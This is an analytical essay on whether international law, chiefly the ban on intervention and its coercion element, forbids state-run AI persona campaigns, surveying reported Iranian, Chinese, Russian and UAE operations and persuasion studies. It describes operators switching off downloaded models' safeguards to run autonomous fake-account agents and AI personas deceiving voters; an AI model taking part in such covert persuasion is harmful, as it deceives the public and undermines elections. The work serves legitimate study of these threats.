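# Does International Law Prohibit State-Run AI Persona Campaigns Aimed at Foreign Publics?

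## What is a state-run AI persona campaign, and how could international law forbid it?

An AI persona is the online identity of an invented person, written or operated by an AI system. A persona campaign coordinates many AI personas to influence a public while hiding the sponsor. When a government sponsors a campaign aimed at the public of another country, the law governing relations between states may apply. Such campaigns exist. The Jerusalem Post's summary (2026) of a New York Times investigation describes state-backed Chinese and Iranian groups that used AI agents to run fake accounts. Governments and lawyers disagree about whether these campaigns are illegal.

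### What counts as a persona campaign

A campaign can qualify even if it consists entirely of accurate statements and ordinary opinions, because the deception lies in who is speaking and in how many independent people seem to agree. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) uses a similar standard. The company, which owns Facebook and Instagram, removes networks that work together to mislead people with false identities, whatever they post and whether the operator is foreign or domestic. Meta can do that under its own terms of service, but a state accusing another state of a breach needs a rule of international law, and states did not draft those rules with fake accounts in mind.

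"Influence operation" is the wider term for any organised effort to change what a foreign audience thinks or does, whether open or covert, true or false. Open state broadcasting is an influence operation but not a persona campaign, because a viewer of RT, the Russian state broadcaster, can find out who pays for it and discount what it says, while someone arguing with a persona cannot. A persona campaign also differs from hacking because it leaves every computer in the target country working as designed. Pijpers (2025), in *Disinformation in cyberspace*, separates operations that attack computers and data from operations that only pass through them to reach people's minds. Persona campaigns are also distinct from leaks of stolen documents, which begin with a theft and in which the documents may well be genuine, and from bribery, which gives a particular person something of value in return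 for a vote or a decision.

Real operations mix these methods. Doppelgänger, the Russian operation that Pijpers examines, cloned the websites of newspapers such as *Le Monde* and *Der Spiegel* and also spread its material through social media. A lawyer has to assess each component of such an operation separately, since a rule that applies to one may not apply to another.

The share of the work done by AI also varies. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, distinguish AI-assisted writing, centrally managed networks of synthetic personas, and adaptive "swarms" of AI agents. Managed networks and swarms meet the definition of a persona campaign, but AI-assisted writing for a real, named outlet does not. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) defines a swarm as a group of AI agents that keep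 persistent identities and memory, coordinate towards a shared goal while varying their tone, adapt to reactions in real time, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. In October 2026 Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues saw no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms at scale and expected mixed teams of humans and AI to come first. But such swarms may be close, since US officials told the New York Times about agents that handled every stage of a campaign, from opening the accounts to coordinating the message.

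Human troll farms did much of this before, but they needed many workers. The Russian campaign around the 2016 US election took hundreds at a site in St. Petersburg, as Swed and Giemza recount in *Elections, AI, and Influence Campaigns*. AI reduces the labor required. Olejnik (2025) showed in *AI Propaganda factories with language models* that small language models on ordinary hardware can write coherent political messages in the voice of a chosen persona. AI also removes a language barrier. Defenders in Taiwan used to spot mainland Chinese operations by mistakes in converting Simplified to Traditional characters, but *Generative Propaganda* (2025), which draws on interviews in Taiwan and India, found that AI helps operators get past that check. Older bots were repetitive and poor at conversation, according to *IO Factory* (2026), so campaigns came in bursts, whereas a language model can keep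 up an argument with a stranger for weeks. It can also write many versions of a message that share a meaning but few words, which weakens detection based on exact copies, as *Human-Centred Risk Mitigation for AI-Mediated Information Manipulation* (2026) points out. Operators can also adapt faster by testing variants on live audiences and spreading the ones that work. DiResta (2026) notes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that it remains uncertain whether any of this changes public opinion.

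### Where the rules come from

States make most international law themselves, through treaties and custom. A treaty is a written agreement that binds the states that join it. Customary international law is unwritten, and it binds all states because states generally follow it and accept it as law. The Statute of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court for disputes between states, refers to custom as "evidence of a general practice accepted as law". In its *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries*, the UN's International Law Commission, a body of jurists that drafts and clarifies general rules, identifies two elements in that phrase, a general practice and its acceptance as law. Lawyers call the second element *opinio juris*.

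No treaty mentions AI persona campaigns. Anyone who argues that they are illegal has to show that older, general rules apply to them. Many of those rules are customary, so it matters how one proves a custom.

The Commission's conclusions, in the annex to the UN General Assembly's *Identification of customary international law* (2018), require separate evidence for each element, state practice and *opinio juris*. The practice must be widespread, representative and consistent, but it need not have lasted for any particular time. It includes governments' actions and statements, and sometimes their inaction. *Opinio juris* means that states act from a sense of legal right or obligation rather than habit. Presidents nearly everywhere greet visiting presidents with a guard of honour, for example, but they do so as a courtesy and not as a legal duty. Evidence of *opinio juris* can come from public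 statements, government legal opinions, diplomatic letters and national court decisions. For online conduct, the most convenient evidence is the national position, a state's published statement of how it thinks international law applies in cyberspace.

Covert conduct does not fit this scheme well. A government that hides its personas, and denies them when caught, is not claiming a right to run them, so its behaviour is practice of a sort but with little *opinio juris*. The silence of targeted states is also hard to interpret. Under the conclusions, a failure to react over time may count as acceptance, but only if states were in a position to react and the circumstances called for it. A state that never discovered the personas could not have reacted to them. If a government condemns foreign personas while running its own, its practice is inconsistent and may count for less as evidence for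 or against a prohibition.

States also adopt non-binding norms, which are shared expectations about responsible behaviour, often in UN reports on information and communications technologies (ICTs, the UN's term for computers, networks and what runs on them). A government that ignores such a norm may lose some standing, but it does not break the law by that act alone. Norms can still influence the law over time. A UN resolution cannot create a customary rule by itself, but it can provide evidence that one exists or help one develop.

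### The two-part test for a wrongful act

To hold a state responsible, a claimant must show that it committed an internationally wrongful act. Under Article 2 of the United Nations' *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), the conduct must be attributable to the state and breach one of its international obligations. These articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments widely treat their core provisions as customary international law.

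Attribution is the legal test for treating the conduct of a person, firm or machine as the conduct of a state. It is simple when a government's own intelligence officers run the personas and gets harder as the government's involvement becomes less direct. Whether there is a breach depends on the rule in question. Because a failure to act can also be wrongful, a state might face a claim for running personas or, on different grounds, for knowingly letting someone else run them from its territory.

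Neither of the two conditions requires damage. The International Law Commission explained in its commentary that whether a claimant must show damage depends on the obligation. This matters for persona campaigns because it is very difficult to prove that a given conversation changed a given vote. The target state needs no such proof if the rule forbids the attempt, but if the rule requires an effect, the claim could fail for lack of proof even when the state has the operators' names and server logs.

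Domestic law does not settle whether one state has wronged the other under international law. The target state may make it a crime to run fake accounts for a foreign government, and the sponsoring state may authorise the practice by statute.

### What happens if no rule applies

On the traditional view, a state is free to run persona campaigns unless a treaty or customary international law prohibits them.

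Anyone who claims that international law forbids a state's conduct must identify the rule that forbids it. The usual authority for this principle is the *Lotus* case, decided in 1927 by the Permanent Court of International Justice, the ICJ's predecessor. On 2 August 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* collided with the Turkish collier *Boz-Kourt* on the high seas, and eight Turkish nationals died. Turkey prosecuted the French officer of the watch. France objected that Turkey had to point to a rule that gave its courts jurisdiction, and Turkey answered that it could prosecute unless a rule forbade it. The court sided with Turkey. It reasoned that the rules binding states come from their own will, expressed in treaties or in usages that they accept as law, so restrictions on their independence cannot be presumed.

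The same judgment supports the opposite presumption when a state acts on foreign territory. The court held that the first restriction on any state is that it must not exercise its power in any form in another state's territory unless a rule permits it. It is far from clear whether a state exercises power in another country when it runs software on servers at home that chats with people there. The 1927 judges were concerned with courts and criminal jurisdiction, so their wording offers limited guidance.

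Judges have also criticized the default. In 2010 the ICJ advised on whether Kosovo's declaration of independence complied with international law. The court looked only for a prohibition and found none. In *Declaration of Judge Simma* (2010), Judge Simma agreed with the answer but criticized the method as "an old, tired view of international law". He wanted the court to consider degrees between forbidden and allowed. He wrote that an act the law tolerates is "not illegal", but not necessarily legal. On his approach, a finding that no rule forbids persona campaigns would not establish that states have a right to run them.

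Espionage is the standard example of conduct in that middle zone. No general treaty bans peacetime spying. Governments jail the spies they catch, expel the diplomats who handled them, and seldom accuse the sending state of breaking international law, partly because they spy too. Some lawyers conclude that spying is lawful. Others think the tolerance covers only gathering information, so a spy's methods, such as entering a country under a false name, can still break other rules.

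Propaganda has a similar history. Pijpers recounts that both the Soviet Union and the United States regularly used disinformation during the Cold War. Targeted states protested, jammed broadcasts and replied with their own propaganda. A few treaties restrict particular kinds of propaganda, but no general ban emerged.

Defenders of the permissive view can point to decades of covert influence that rarely led to legal claims, but it is debatable how far this history applies to AI personas. States came to tolerate radio stations, planted articles and human agents when posing as a few thousand citizens required a large staff, and many targets never knew enough to object. International law may also leave fewer information operations unregulated than the permissive view assumes. Van Benthem argues in *Information Operations under International Law* that general rules already regulate many of them,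 including some that no treaty mentions, through prohibitions, permissions and duties to act.

### One invented campaign in four versions

A fixed set of facts makes these rules easier to test. State A's intelligence service operates 5,000 AI personas that pose as citizens of State B on the social media platforms that people in B ordinarily use. The personas are active for the eight weeks before B's national election. The two states are at peace. The service's own staff run the system from servers in A. They hack nothing, steal no documents and pay nobody in B. At 20 messages per persona per day, the campaign would produce 5.6 million messages. B uncovers it shortly after the vote, A denies everything, and nobody can establish whether the campaign changed the result.

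Those facts stay the same throughout. Only what the personas write differs.

| Version | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opinions under false identities | A "retired nurse" tells a neighbourhood group that B should leave its military alliance and vote for the party that promises to do so. |
| 2 | Fabricated facts about a candidate | Personas circulate forged bank records that appear to show the leading candidate taking a bribe. |
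| 3 | False voting instructions | Personas tell one party's supporters that polling day has moved, or that they can vote by text message. |
| 4 | Incitement to riot | Personas urge people to storm the building where officials are counting votes, and name the street and the hour. |

The only lie in Version 1 is about who is speaking. A real citizen of B could post every one of those messages, and in most democracies the law would protect them. Version 2 adds a lie about a person, which may change how somebody wants to vote. The lie in Version 3 can make people lose their vote after they have decided how to cast it, without persuading them of anything about the candidates. Version 4 is the most likely to get somebody killed, though it need not contain any false statement beyond the identities themselves.

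## What have states been caught doing, and does it change minds?

State A's 5,000 personas would be a large network compared with the campaigns that investigators exposed in 2026. The largest set of fake accounts that Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) ties to a government had about 300. Real campaigns are also messier than the hypothetical one, and often nobody can prove who paid for them.

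Most of the public evidence comes from companies that banned the operators. These are social media platforms, which see the posts, and AI developers, which see the prompts. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sometimes catches operators while they are still planning a campaign, but it can't see what happens to the material after they publish it elsewhere. Anthropic and its competitor OpenAI both rate campaigns on the Brookings Institution's six-category Breakout Scale. Category One is for campaigns that stay inside one community on one platform, and the higher categories require wider spread. The ratings reflect how far material travelled, so even a high rating is poor evidence that anybody changed their mind.

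### AI agents with their own accounts

On 18 September 2026, the New York Times investigation *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026) revealed the nearest thing to a fully automated persona campaign. The operators built agents from downloaded Chinese AI models, in most cases after switching off the models' safeguards against creating fake accounts. Hundreds of these agents then spread false posts about politics and current events on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok.

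Iran's campaign has been described in the most detail publicly. Its accounts posed as ordinary Americans in big cities, according to *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), a reprint of the Times article. They tagged journalists and politicians in comments, shared popular memes and attacked the Republican Party. This is close to Version 1 of the invented campaign. Nearly 80,000 accounts followed them during the first half of 2026, but that number is hard to interpret because fake accounts follow each other. In one commercial network that Anthropic examined, many of the early followers were fake personas. The people who described the Iranian and Chinese campaigns to the Times called them crude.

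Investigators traced two further agent campaigns to private Israeli companies. One was IntelEye, a Tel Aviv firm whose founders came from the spyware maker NSO Group. Its agents commented on Israel's upcoming election, posting both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. A US official said the agents had created thousands of accounts. According to The Jerusalem Post, IntelEye's co-founder, Maor Sellek, said the firm had instead bought 10,000 accounts and given them to agents, that only about 1,000 of them worked, and that the comments had little success. Sellek also denied that IntelEye runs influence campaigns and called the project defensive research. The case shows that a small company can buy the components of an agent campaign. But on either account, a private firm was addressing its own country's voters, so the case falls outside the question of what one state may do to another's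 public.

An August 2026 report from Meta partly corroborates this. It describes AI built into automated systems that write, adapt and distribute posts with little human help, and it identifies Iranian and Israeli campaigns that used AI. But it gives no details of those campaigns, according to *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps*, so the follower count and the description of how the agents worked still come mainly from unnamed officials and researchers.

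### Invented journalists and a false think tank

OpenAI's investigators found a more old-fashioned approach that spread further. *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, covers an Iranian operation that OpenAI named Bogus Bylines and a Russian one it named Dark Clark.

The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, supposedly from Western countries, and used ChatGPT to polish long articles and write pitches to editors. They placed nearly 100 articles, mostly about the conflict between the United States and Iran, in roughly a dozen small and medium-sized outlets. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) dates the earliest article to July 2025 and the latest to October 2026. It also describes one of the seven, "Ervin B. Hoskins", whose biography called him an American freelance writer although Instagram's transparency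 page placed the account in Iran.

One outlet that ran the operation's articles had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, as Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The articles found an audience because real editors published them, while the operation's comments on social media drew few likes, views or replies. OpenAI did not name a sponsor, but thought the work looked like a commercial contractor's.

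The Dark Clark operation is named after "Mia Clark", the invented head of the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. The operators worked in Russian, apparently from Russia. They hired real people in Latin America, who seem not to have known whom they were working for and who wrote most of the center's original material. The operators used ChatGPT for other tasks, including fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. They also impersonated officials and tricked schools into holding events that could be used in anti-Ukrainian propaganda, according to *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026).

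Some of the fakes got a reaction. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a forged recording in which Ukraine's consul in Ecuador appeared to insult Ecuadorians. During anti-government protests in Bolivia in May 2026, the operators released a clip in which a supposed employee of the state water company warned that the government was about to declare an emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The government had to issue a denial.

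OpenAI put the Russian campaign in Category Five and the Iranian one in Category Four. Few of the operations it tracks rank above Category Two. The operators' prompts showed a strong interest in Politology, a successor to the influence arm of the Wagner mercenary group, but OpenAI did not attribute Dark Clark to any Russian agency. Anthropic, writing about a separate case, cites an assessment that Russia's foreign intelligence service took control of Politology in late 2023. Calling Dark Clark a state campaign therefore requires proof of links between the operators and Politology and between Politology and the state.

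Two earlier OpenAI reports show how much the method varies. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a campaign that used the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel, as its front. Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* gives the campaign's rating as the lower end of Category Three. In OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), the operators targeted a single influencer, posting comments as invented Americans and Chinese immigrants to encourage that person to keep criticizing the United States. Because the comments were aimed at one person, counting their views would not have measured whether they worked.

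### Governments, contractors and their clients

Anthropic's report describes nine influence cases from December 2025 to August 2026. The clearest example of a government persona network is one it attributes with high confidence to United Arab Emirates officials. An operator ran an AI persona called "Deadshot", whose standing instructions were to dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood worldwide. The operator paid for fake influencer accounts, copied the identity of a real human rights group, and wrote testimony for two people to give at the UN Human Rights Council. In internal reports, the operation called the network's apparent independence its "greatest strategic asset".

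In Iran, people working in or for three state propaganda institutions used Claude to write doctrine manuals, persona systems and lists of targets. One of them said the job of Iran's cultural attachés was "not to be the narrator, but the director". Private vendors offered similar services. A Turkish company built a system that profiled Malaysian voters by race and religion in each constituency, and a French advertising agency ran fictional newspapers that took opposite political sides in different countries. Anthropic found no government directing the French network.

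| Operation | Who ran it | Main audience | Size | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Clark | Operators in Russia, agency unproven | Latin America | One false think tank with real staff | 5 |
| Bogus Bylines | Operators in Iran, sponsor unproven | Readers of foreign-affairs sites | 7 invented journalists, nearly 100 articles | 4 |
| Radio Lengo Songo | Russian state-directed | Central African Republic | Daily radio output, plus Telegram | 4 |
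| "Deadshot" | UAE officials | European politicians, UN bodies, social media users | About 300 fake influencer accounts | 3 |
| "Soft war" programme | Three Iranian state-aligned institutions | Iranians and foreign publics | Paid promotion on over 100 Iranian channels | 3 |
| Malaysian platform | Turkish company | Malaysian voters | About 1,000 X accounts | 2 |
| Fictional newspapers | French advertising agency | Six continents | About 70 sites, 8,913 articles, over 250 commenting accounts | 2 |

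The large networks of fake accounts rank lowest in the table. The operations above them used outlets that already had an audience, such as newspapers or a radio station. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to produce material for a local station founded by the Wagner Group, and presented it as the work of Central African journalists. Anthropic found that most of the content in its nine cases drew little or no real engagement, and that state media with established channels achieved the widest reach.

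Russia's CopyCop network also relies more on websites than on personas. Recorded Future, a threat-intelligence company, reported in September 2025 that CopyCop had set up more than 300 sites that year, many of them posing as news outlets in the United States, France, Canada and Germany. It named John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, as the likely operator, with support from a Moscow think tank and Russian military intelligence. The network runs modified versions of Meta's downloadable Llama 3 model on its own machines. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied DCWeekly, a site linked to the same network, before and after its operators adopted a language model. Afterward, the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers in a survey experiment found them about as persuasive as the earlier ones.

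CopyCop and the agent campaigns point to a gap in the evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic can report only on people who use their models. When a government runs a downloaded model on its own hardware, no AI company can read the prompts or close the account. The record may therefore overrepresent careless operators and may be missing the best campaigns. But Anthropic says it publishes its most notable cases, so the typical attempt is presumably weaker than the ones it reports.

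### Evidence from the 2016 US election

The best study of how such a campaign affected the people who saw it predates AI personas. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter in the 2016 US election* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) covers the St. Petersburg troll farm that posed as Americans in 2016. The researchers surveyed about 1,500 American Twitter users more than once during the campaign, then matched their answers to the posts that could have appeared in each person's feed.

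Just 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposures to the trolls' posts. The most exposed users were mostly strong Republicans, who needed little persuasion to vote for Donald Trump. Everyone saw far more posts from American news organisations and politicians than from the trolls. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarization or voting.

This is good evidence that the troll accounts did not swing large numbers of Twitter users. But the study did not cover Facebook or Instagram, where the agency was also active, or the leaks of stolen Democratic Party emails. With 1,500 people, it was too small to detect an effect of a few votes in every ten thousand. The 2016 accounts also mostly broadcast messages instead of holding conversations.

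### Persuasion experiments with AI

Conversation seems to make AI models more persuasive. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with nearly 77,000 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position, discussed it with a model, and rated it again. Talking to a model moved people roughly 40 to 50% more than reading a short message written by the same model. Tailoring arguments to the individual added little. Training a model specifically to persuade raised its effect by up to 51%, and prompting it to pack in facts and evidence also helped. A system optimized in these ways shifted opinion by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. It also made more false claims, which might concern a covert state operator less than a company.

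People are harder to persuade about candidates in a real election. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), about 2,300 Americans talked to a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards Trump. These shifts are small, but larger than researchers usually measure for political advertisements. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by around 10 points.

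Neither experiment reproduces a persona campaign. The researchers recruited and paid people to give a model their attention for several minutes, with nobody arguing back. A real persona has to evade the platform's detection systems, reach someone open to persuasion, and get a reply. Any effect it has then competes with weeks of news, advertising and family arguments, and partly fades. Moving four points along a scale is also different from changing a vote, because most people who move stay on the same side. However, Lin and colleagues told participants that they were talking to an AI, and people might trust a persona more because it claims to be a neighbour.

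In April 2025 the moderators of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum whose members invite others to argue them out of an opinion, revealed that University of Zurich researchers had secretly run AI accounts there for months as an experiment. Some posed as a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor. According to the researchers' draft, the AI comments earned the forum's marker for a changed mind at three to six times the usual rate. The researchers abandoned publication after an outcry over the lack of consent. Their result suggests that disguised models can persuade strangers at least as well as people do, but the forum's users, unlike most voters, had volunteered to be persuaded.

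The invented campaign's effect on an election depends on how many votes its conversations change and how close the race is. As a rough estimate, suppose each of State A's 5,000 personas has one real conversation a day for 56 days, or 280,000 conversations in total. If one in a hundred changes a vote, the campaign moves 2,800 votes, about 0.03% of an electorate of 10 million. That wouldn't change the result of most elections, but it might change a very close one, since Florida decided the 2000 US presidential election by 537 votes. The one-in-a-hundred rate is an assumption, and no study has established the true rate.

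All this research is about changing opinions, so it bears mainly on Versions 1 and 2. Version 3 does not depend on persuasion, and Version 4 needs only a few dozen people, who may have been angry already. Whether the law requires proof of any such effect depends partly on what counts as coercion.

### Harm without persuasion

A campaign that persuades nobody can still distort how citizens judge one another's opinions. People take cues from what others seem to think, and a crowd of personas can make a fringe opinion look common. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, an article by Schroeder, Cha and colleagues since published in *Science*, calls this synthetic consensus. According to the article, AI agents could map a social network, find the communities most open to a message and join them. They could also flood the web with text aimed at the AI models that will later train on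 it, so a post might have an effect even if no human reads it. The article is a forecast by specialists and does not measure any such swarm in operation.

Operations that reach few people can matter too. An Iranian opposition movement, the People's Mojahedin, ran the most intimate operation in Anthropic's report, with no state behind it. Its operators had an AI agent study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, then hold live political conversations in the activist's voice with the activist's contacts, some of them inside Iran. The operators also used the messages to compile psychological profiles of dozens of people. The operation was rated Category Two on the Breakout Scale, the same as the French agency's largely unread newspapers, although the damage to someone who confided in the wrong account could be severe.

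Discovering a persona campaign may also lower trust. A citizen of B who learns that thousands of "neighbours" were software may start to doubt the real ones, and a politician caught on a genuine recording can more easily dismiss it as fake. There is little direct evidence that persona campaigns have had this effect, but a related finding makes it plausible. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) tested fact-checking, media literacy advice and news coverage of misinformation on people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. These measures made people less likely to believe false claims, but also less likely to believe true ones. B's government might therefore add to the damage by publicizing State A's campaign, even if hardly anyone had noticed the personas while they were active.

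## Does deceiving voters count as coercing their state?

The ban on intervention has the firmest basis of the general rules that might make State A's campaign illegal. Governments agree that it exists, applies online and protects elections, but they disagree about coercion, the element that separates unlawful intervention from ordinary influence. State A lied to voters, at the very least about who was talking to them, but it made no threats and caused no damage. Whether it violated the ban therefore depends on whether deception can count as coercion.

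### The rule from *Nicaragua*

The standard statement of the rule comes from the ICJ's 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States*. The United States had armed and trained the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government, and the court ruled against it. The court explained in paragraph 205 that a prohibited intervention has two elements: it concerns matters that each state may decide freely, such as its political system and foreign policy, and it uses "methods of coercion" to interfere with those decisions. The court called coercion the "very essence" of prohibited intervention and said the most obvious examples are military action and support for armed groups inside another country.

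The judges relied in part on the Friendly Relations Declaration, which the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote in 1970, and treated it as evidence of customary law. Under the declaration, no state has the right to intervene in another's affairs "directly or indirectly, for any reason whatever". It covers military, political and economic coercion, as well as inciting subversive activities aimed at the violent overthrow of another government.

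Lawyers call the matters that a state may decide freely its *domaine réservé*. Elections are their usual first example, and the national positions in CCDCOE's *Prohibition of intervention* show that governments agree. This page of the online Cyber Law Toolkit, published by a NATO-accredited research centre in Tallinn, had gathered 32 official statements on the rule by July 2024. A state's *domaine réservé* shrinks as it accepts international obligations, but no treaty requires State B to elect a particular candidate. All four versions of the campaign therefore meet this element.

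The court never defined coercion. Corn's *Covert Deception, Strategic Fraud, and the Rule of Prohibited Intervention* warns against reading too much into paragraph 205, because the judges explained the rule only as far as they needed to resolve a dispute about arming rebels. The judgment does show that heavy pressure can be lawful. The United States also cut its import quota for Nicaraguan sugar by 90% and later imposed a trade embargo, and the court did not regard either as an unlawful intervention.

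### Forcing a state to act against its will

On the strictest reading, coercion means compulsion. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a restatement of the law by experts convened by the CCDCOE, takes this view. Under its Rule 66, a coercive act is one designed to take away another state's freedom of choice and make it act, or refrain from acting, against its will. The manual is not binding, and the centre began work on a third edition in 2021, but many governments define coercion in nearly the same way. Norway excludes activities that are "merely influential or persuasive". Denmark requires an effort designed to have "a decisive impact". Canada and the Czech Republic both treat propaganda as lawful.

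This reading is attractive because it does not outlaw normal politics. In 2016 President Barack Obama urged British voters to stay in the European Union and warned that Britain would otherwise be at the "back of the queue" for a trade deal. Wheatley (2019), in *Regulating the Frontiers of Hybrid-Warfare*, treats this as plain interference in British politics, but interference is unlawful only if it is also coercive. Voters were free to ignore Obama, and 52% voted to leave. If changing voters' minds counted as coercion, his speech would be coercive, along with much of what embassies do every week.

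Nearly everybody agrees about one case, tampering with the vote count, but compulsion does not describe it well. The United States, Britain, Australia and Norway have all described operations that alter election results as a breach. Yet if State A hacked State B's election computers and secretly changed the count, B's election commission would announce the wrong winner in good faith, without giving in to any pressure.

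Wheatley's solution is to distinguish coercion of the will from coercion of the body. A gunman who demands "your money or your life" coerces your will. If he forces your finger onto your phone to unlock your bank account, he coerces your body, and you make no decision. Hacking a vote count is coercion of the second kind, since it turns the electoral commission into a mechanical instrument. This explains why hacking an election is coercive without treating persuasion as coercion too, since a voter who has argued for three weeks with an AI persona posing as a nurse still chooses a candidate herself.

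Version 3 is harder to classify. A voter may stay at home on polling day because a persona told her that the date had moved. She wanted to vote and lost the chance, much as she would have if a hacker had deleted her from the register.

### Taking away a state's control

Under Australia's 2020 position, a state acts coercively if it in effect removes another state's power to "control, decide upon or govern" inherently sovereign matters. Britain took a similar view in 2022, when Suella Braverman, then Attorney General, argued that coercion can go beyond forcing a particular decision and include depriving a state of its "freedom of control". On this reading, a saboteur who wrecks a voter-registration system just to cause chaos coerces the state even though he demands nothing.

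The loss-of-control reading is harder to apply when the target is a voter's opinion. A democratic government is not entitled to control how its citizens vote, so B's government loses no power when a persona persuades someone to change parties. It does control the running of the election, including the date, the register and the count. Braverman's electoral examples all involved interference with that process, such as disrupting vote-counting systems or preventing people from registering. In the same speech, she described routine "influencing activities" as a legitimate part of international relations. So the loss-of-control reading is broader than the strict one, but it helps B mainly with Version 3.

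New Zealand's position complicates this. *The Application of International Law to State Activity in Cyberspace* (MFAT, 2025), its foreign ministry's current statement, gives several examples of activity that might be an unlawful intervention. One is a "prolonged and coordinated" disinformation campaign that seriously weakens a government's work to protect public health in a pandemic. This example involves no hacking. People believe lies and perhaps refuse a vaccine, and the state then cannot carry out its policy. If that is coercion, lying to citizens can coerce their state.

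Lying to voters doesn't necessarily coerce their state. Disinformation about a vaccination campaign frustrates the government's goal of getting people vaccinated, but a government running an election should have no goal about who wins. Version 3 resembles the vaccination case because it frustrates the state's aim of giving every citizen a vote. Version 1 doesn't obviously frustrate any aim of the state. B might reply that the personas defeat its policy of keeping hidden foreign actors out of its elections, and many countries have laws to that effect. But if breaking such laws were enough for coercion, a government could widen the international ban just by legislating, for example by making all foreign comment on its elections a crime.

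### Bending a state's will

Germany's 2021 position puts more weight on consequences. In its view, a state coerces another only if it significantly influences or thwarts the other's internal processes and the target's will is "manifestly bent". Online measures qualify if they are "comparable in scale and effect to coercion in non-cyber contexts". Germany also cautions against assuming coercion too quickly, and does not count sharp criticism or persistent attempts to persuade a government as coercion.

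The German examples include a state using disinformation to incite riots that seriously disrupt voting, which Germany compares to supporting insurgents. They also include disinformation that discourages significant groups of citizens from voting or badly erodes trust in political institutions. These examples cover Version 4, and also Version 3 if it reaches enough people.

Two other governments reason similarly. Poland considers that a wide-scale, targeted disinformation campaign may breach the rule, particularly if it leads to unrest that the state must deal with. In its 2024 position, Austria says it would be a prohibited intervention for a state to spread false stories of corruption about another country's government until that government resigns. This example is very close to Version 2, in which the personas circulate forged bank records. But the government in Austria's example resigns,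 whereas nobody can establish whether State A's forgeries changed anything.

That is also the main weakness of the German reading. B would have to show that its will was bent, and even the careful study of the Russian trolls in 2016 found no measurable effect on votes. Germany could reply, correctly, that the consequences on its list are easier to observe than a change of opinion. Investigators can count injured police officers, or people who turned up at a polling station on the wrong day. But relying on visible consequences favours the most skilful operators, because the hardest campaign to bring under the rule would be one that changed 3,000 minds in a tight race and left no trace except the result.

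### Treating deception like force

Corn, a former US Cyber Command lawyer, thinks the debate concentrates too much on coercion. In his view, the rule exists to protect a state's free will over its own affairs, and both force and deception can override that will. He argues that covert deception should count as constructive coercion, meaning that the law should treat it as coercion even without force or threats.

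Corn supports this argument with examples from national law. Burglary at common law required a "breaking", and judges counted entry by deception as a constructive breaking. English courts have recognised larceny by trick since at least 1779. Modern human trafficking laws cover recruitment by fraud as well as by violence. Corn also cites the US indictment of 13 Russians and three companies over the St. Petersburg troll farm, in which prosecutors charged a conspiracy to defraud the United States by obstructing the agencies that enforce disclosure of foreign political activity. He concludes that because legal systems commonly treat deceit as a way of defeating free choice, states can use that shared principle to interpret the ban on intervention.

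These comparisons are not enough to establish Corn's claim. Laws on trafficking list fraud next to coercion, which suggests that their drafters considered them different. Wheatley draws the same distinction, arguing that manipulation influences a decision, perhaps immorally, but the person still makes it. In his example, an intelligence agency tries to cost a president the election by releasing a convincing fake video of him committing sexual offences. Wheatley considers this manipulative but not, by itself, coercive.

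Criminal law has traditionally distinguished two sorts of fraud. In fraud in the factum, the victim does not know what she is doing, like someone who signs away her house believing that the paper is a receipt. In fraud in the inducement, she knows what she is signing but has believed a lie about whether it is a good deal. The older cases on consent took fraud in the factum more seriously. A citizen who "votes" by text message because a persona told her she could resembles the victim of fraud in the factum, while one who rejects a candidate over forged bank records resembles the victim of fraud in the inducement. Corn notes that American law has been moving away from the distinction, at least for rape, but his analogy is still much stronger for Version 3 than for Version 2.

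It is weakest for Version 1, where the opinions may be sincere and shared by many citizens. Corn still has a good argument here, separate from the one about burglary. When a foreign government speaks openly, the target can put the message in context and answer it. Covert deception aims to prevent this. Voters cannot discount a message whose source they do not know, and B's government cannot rebut A if it doesn't know that A is speaking.

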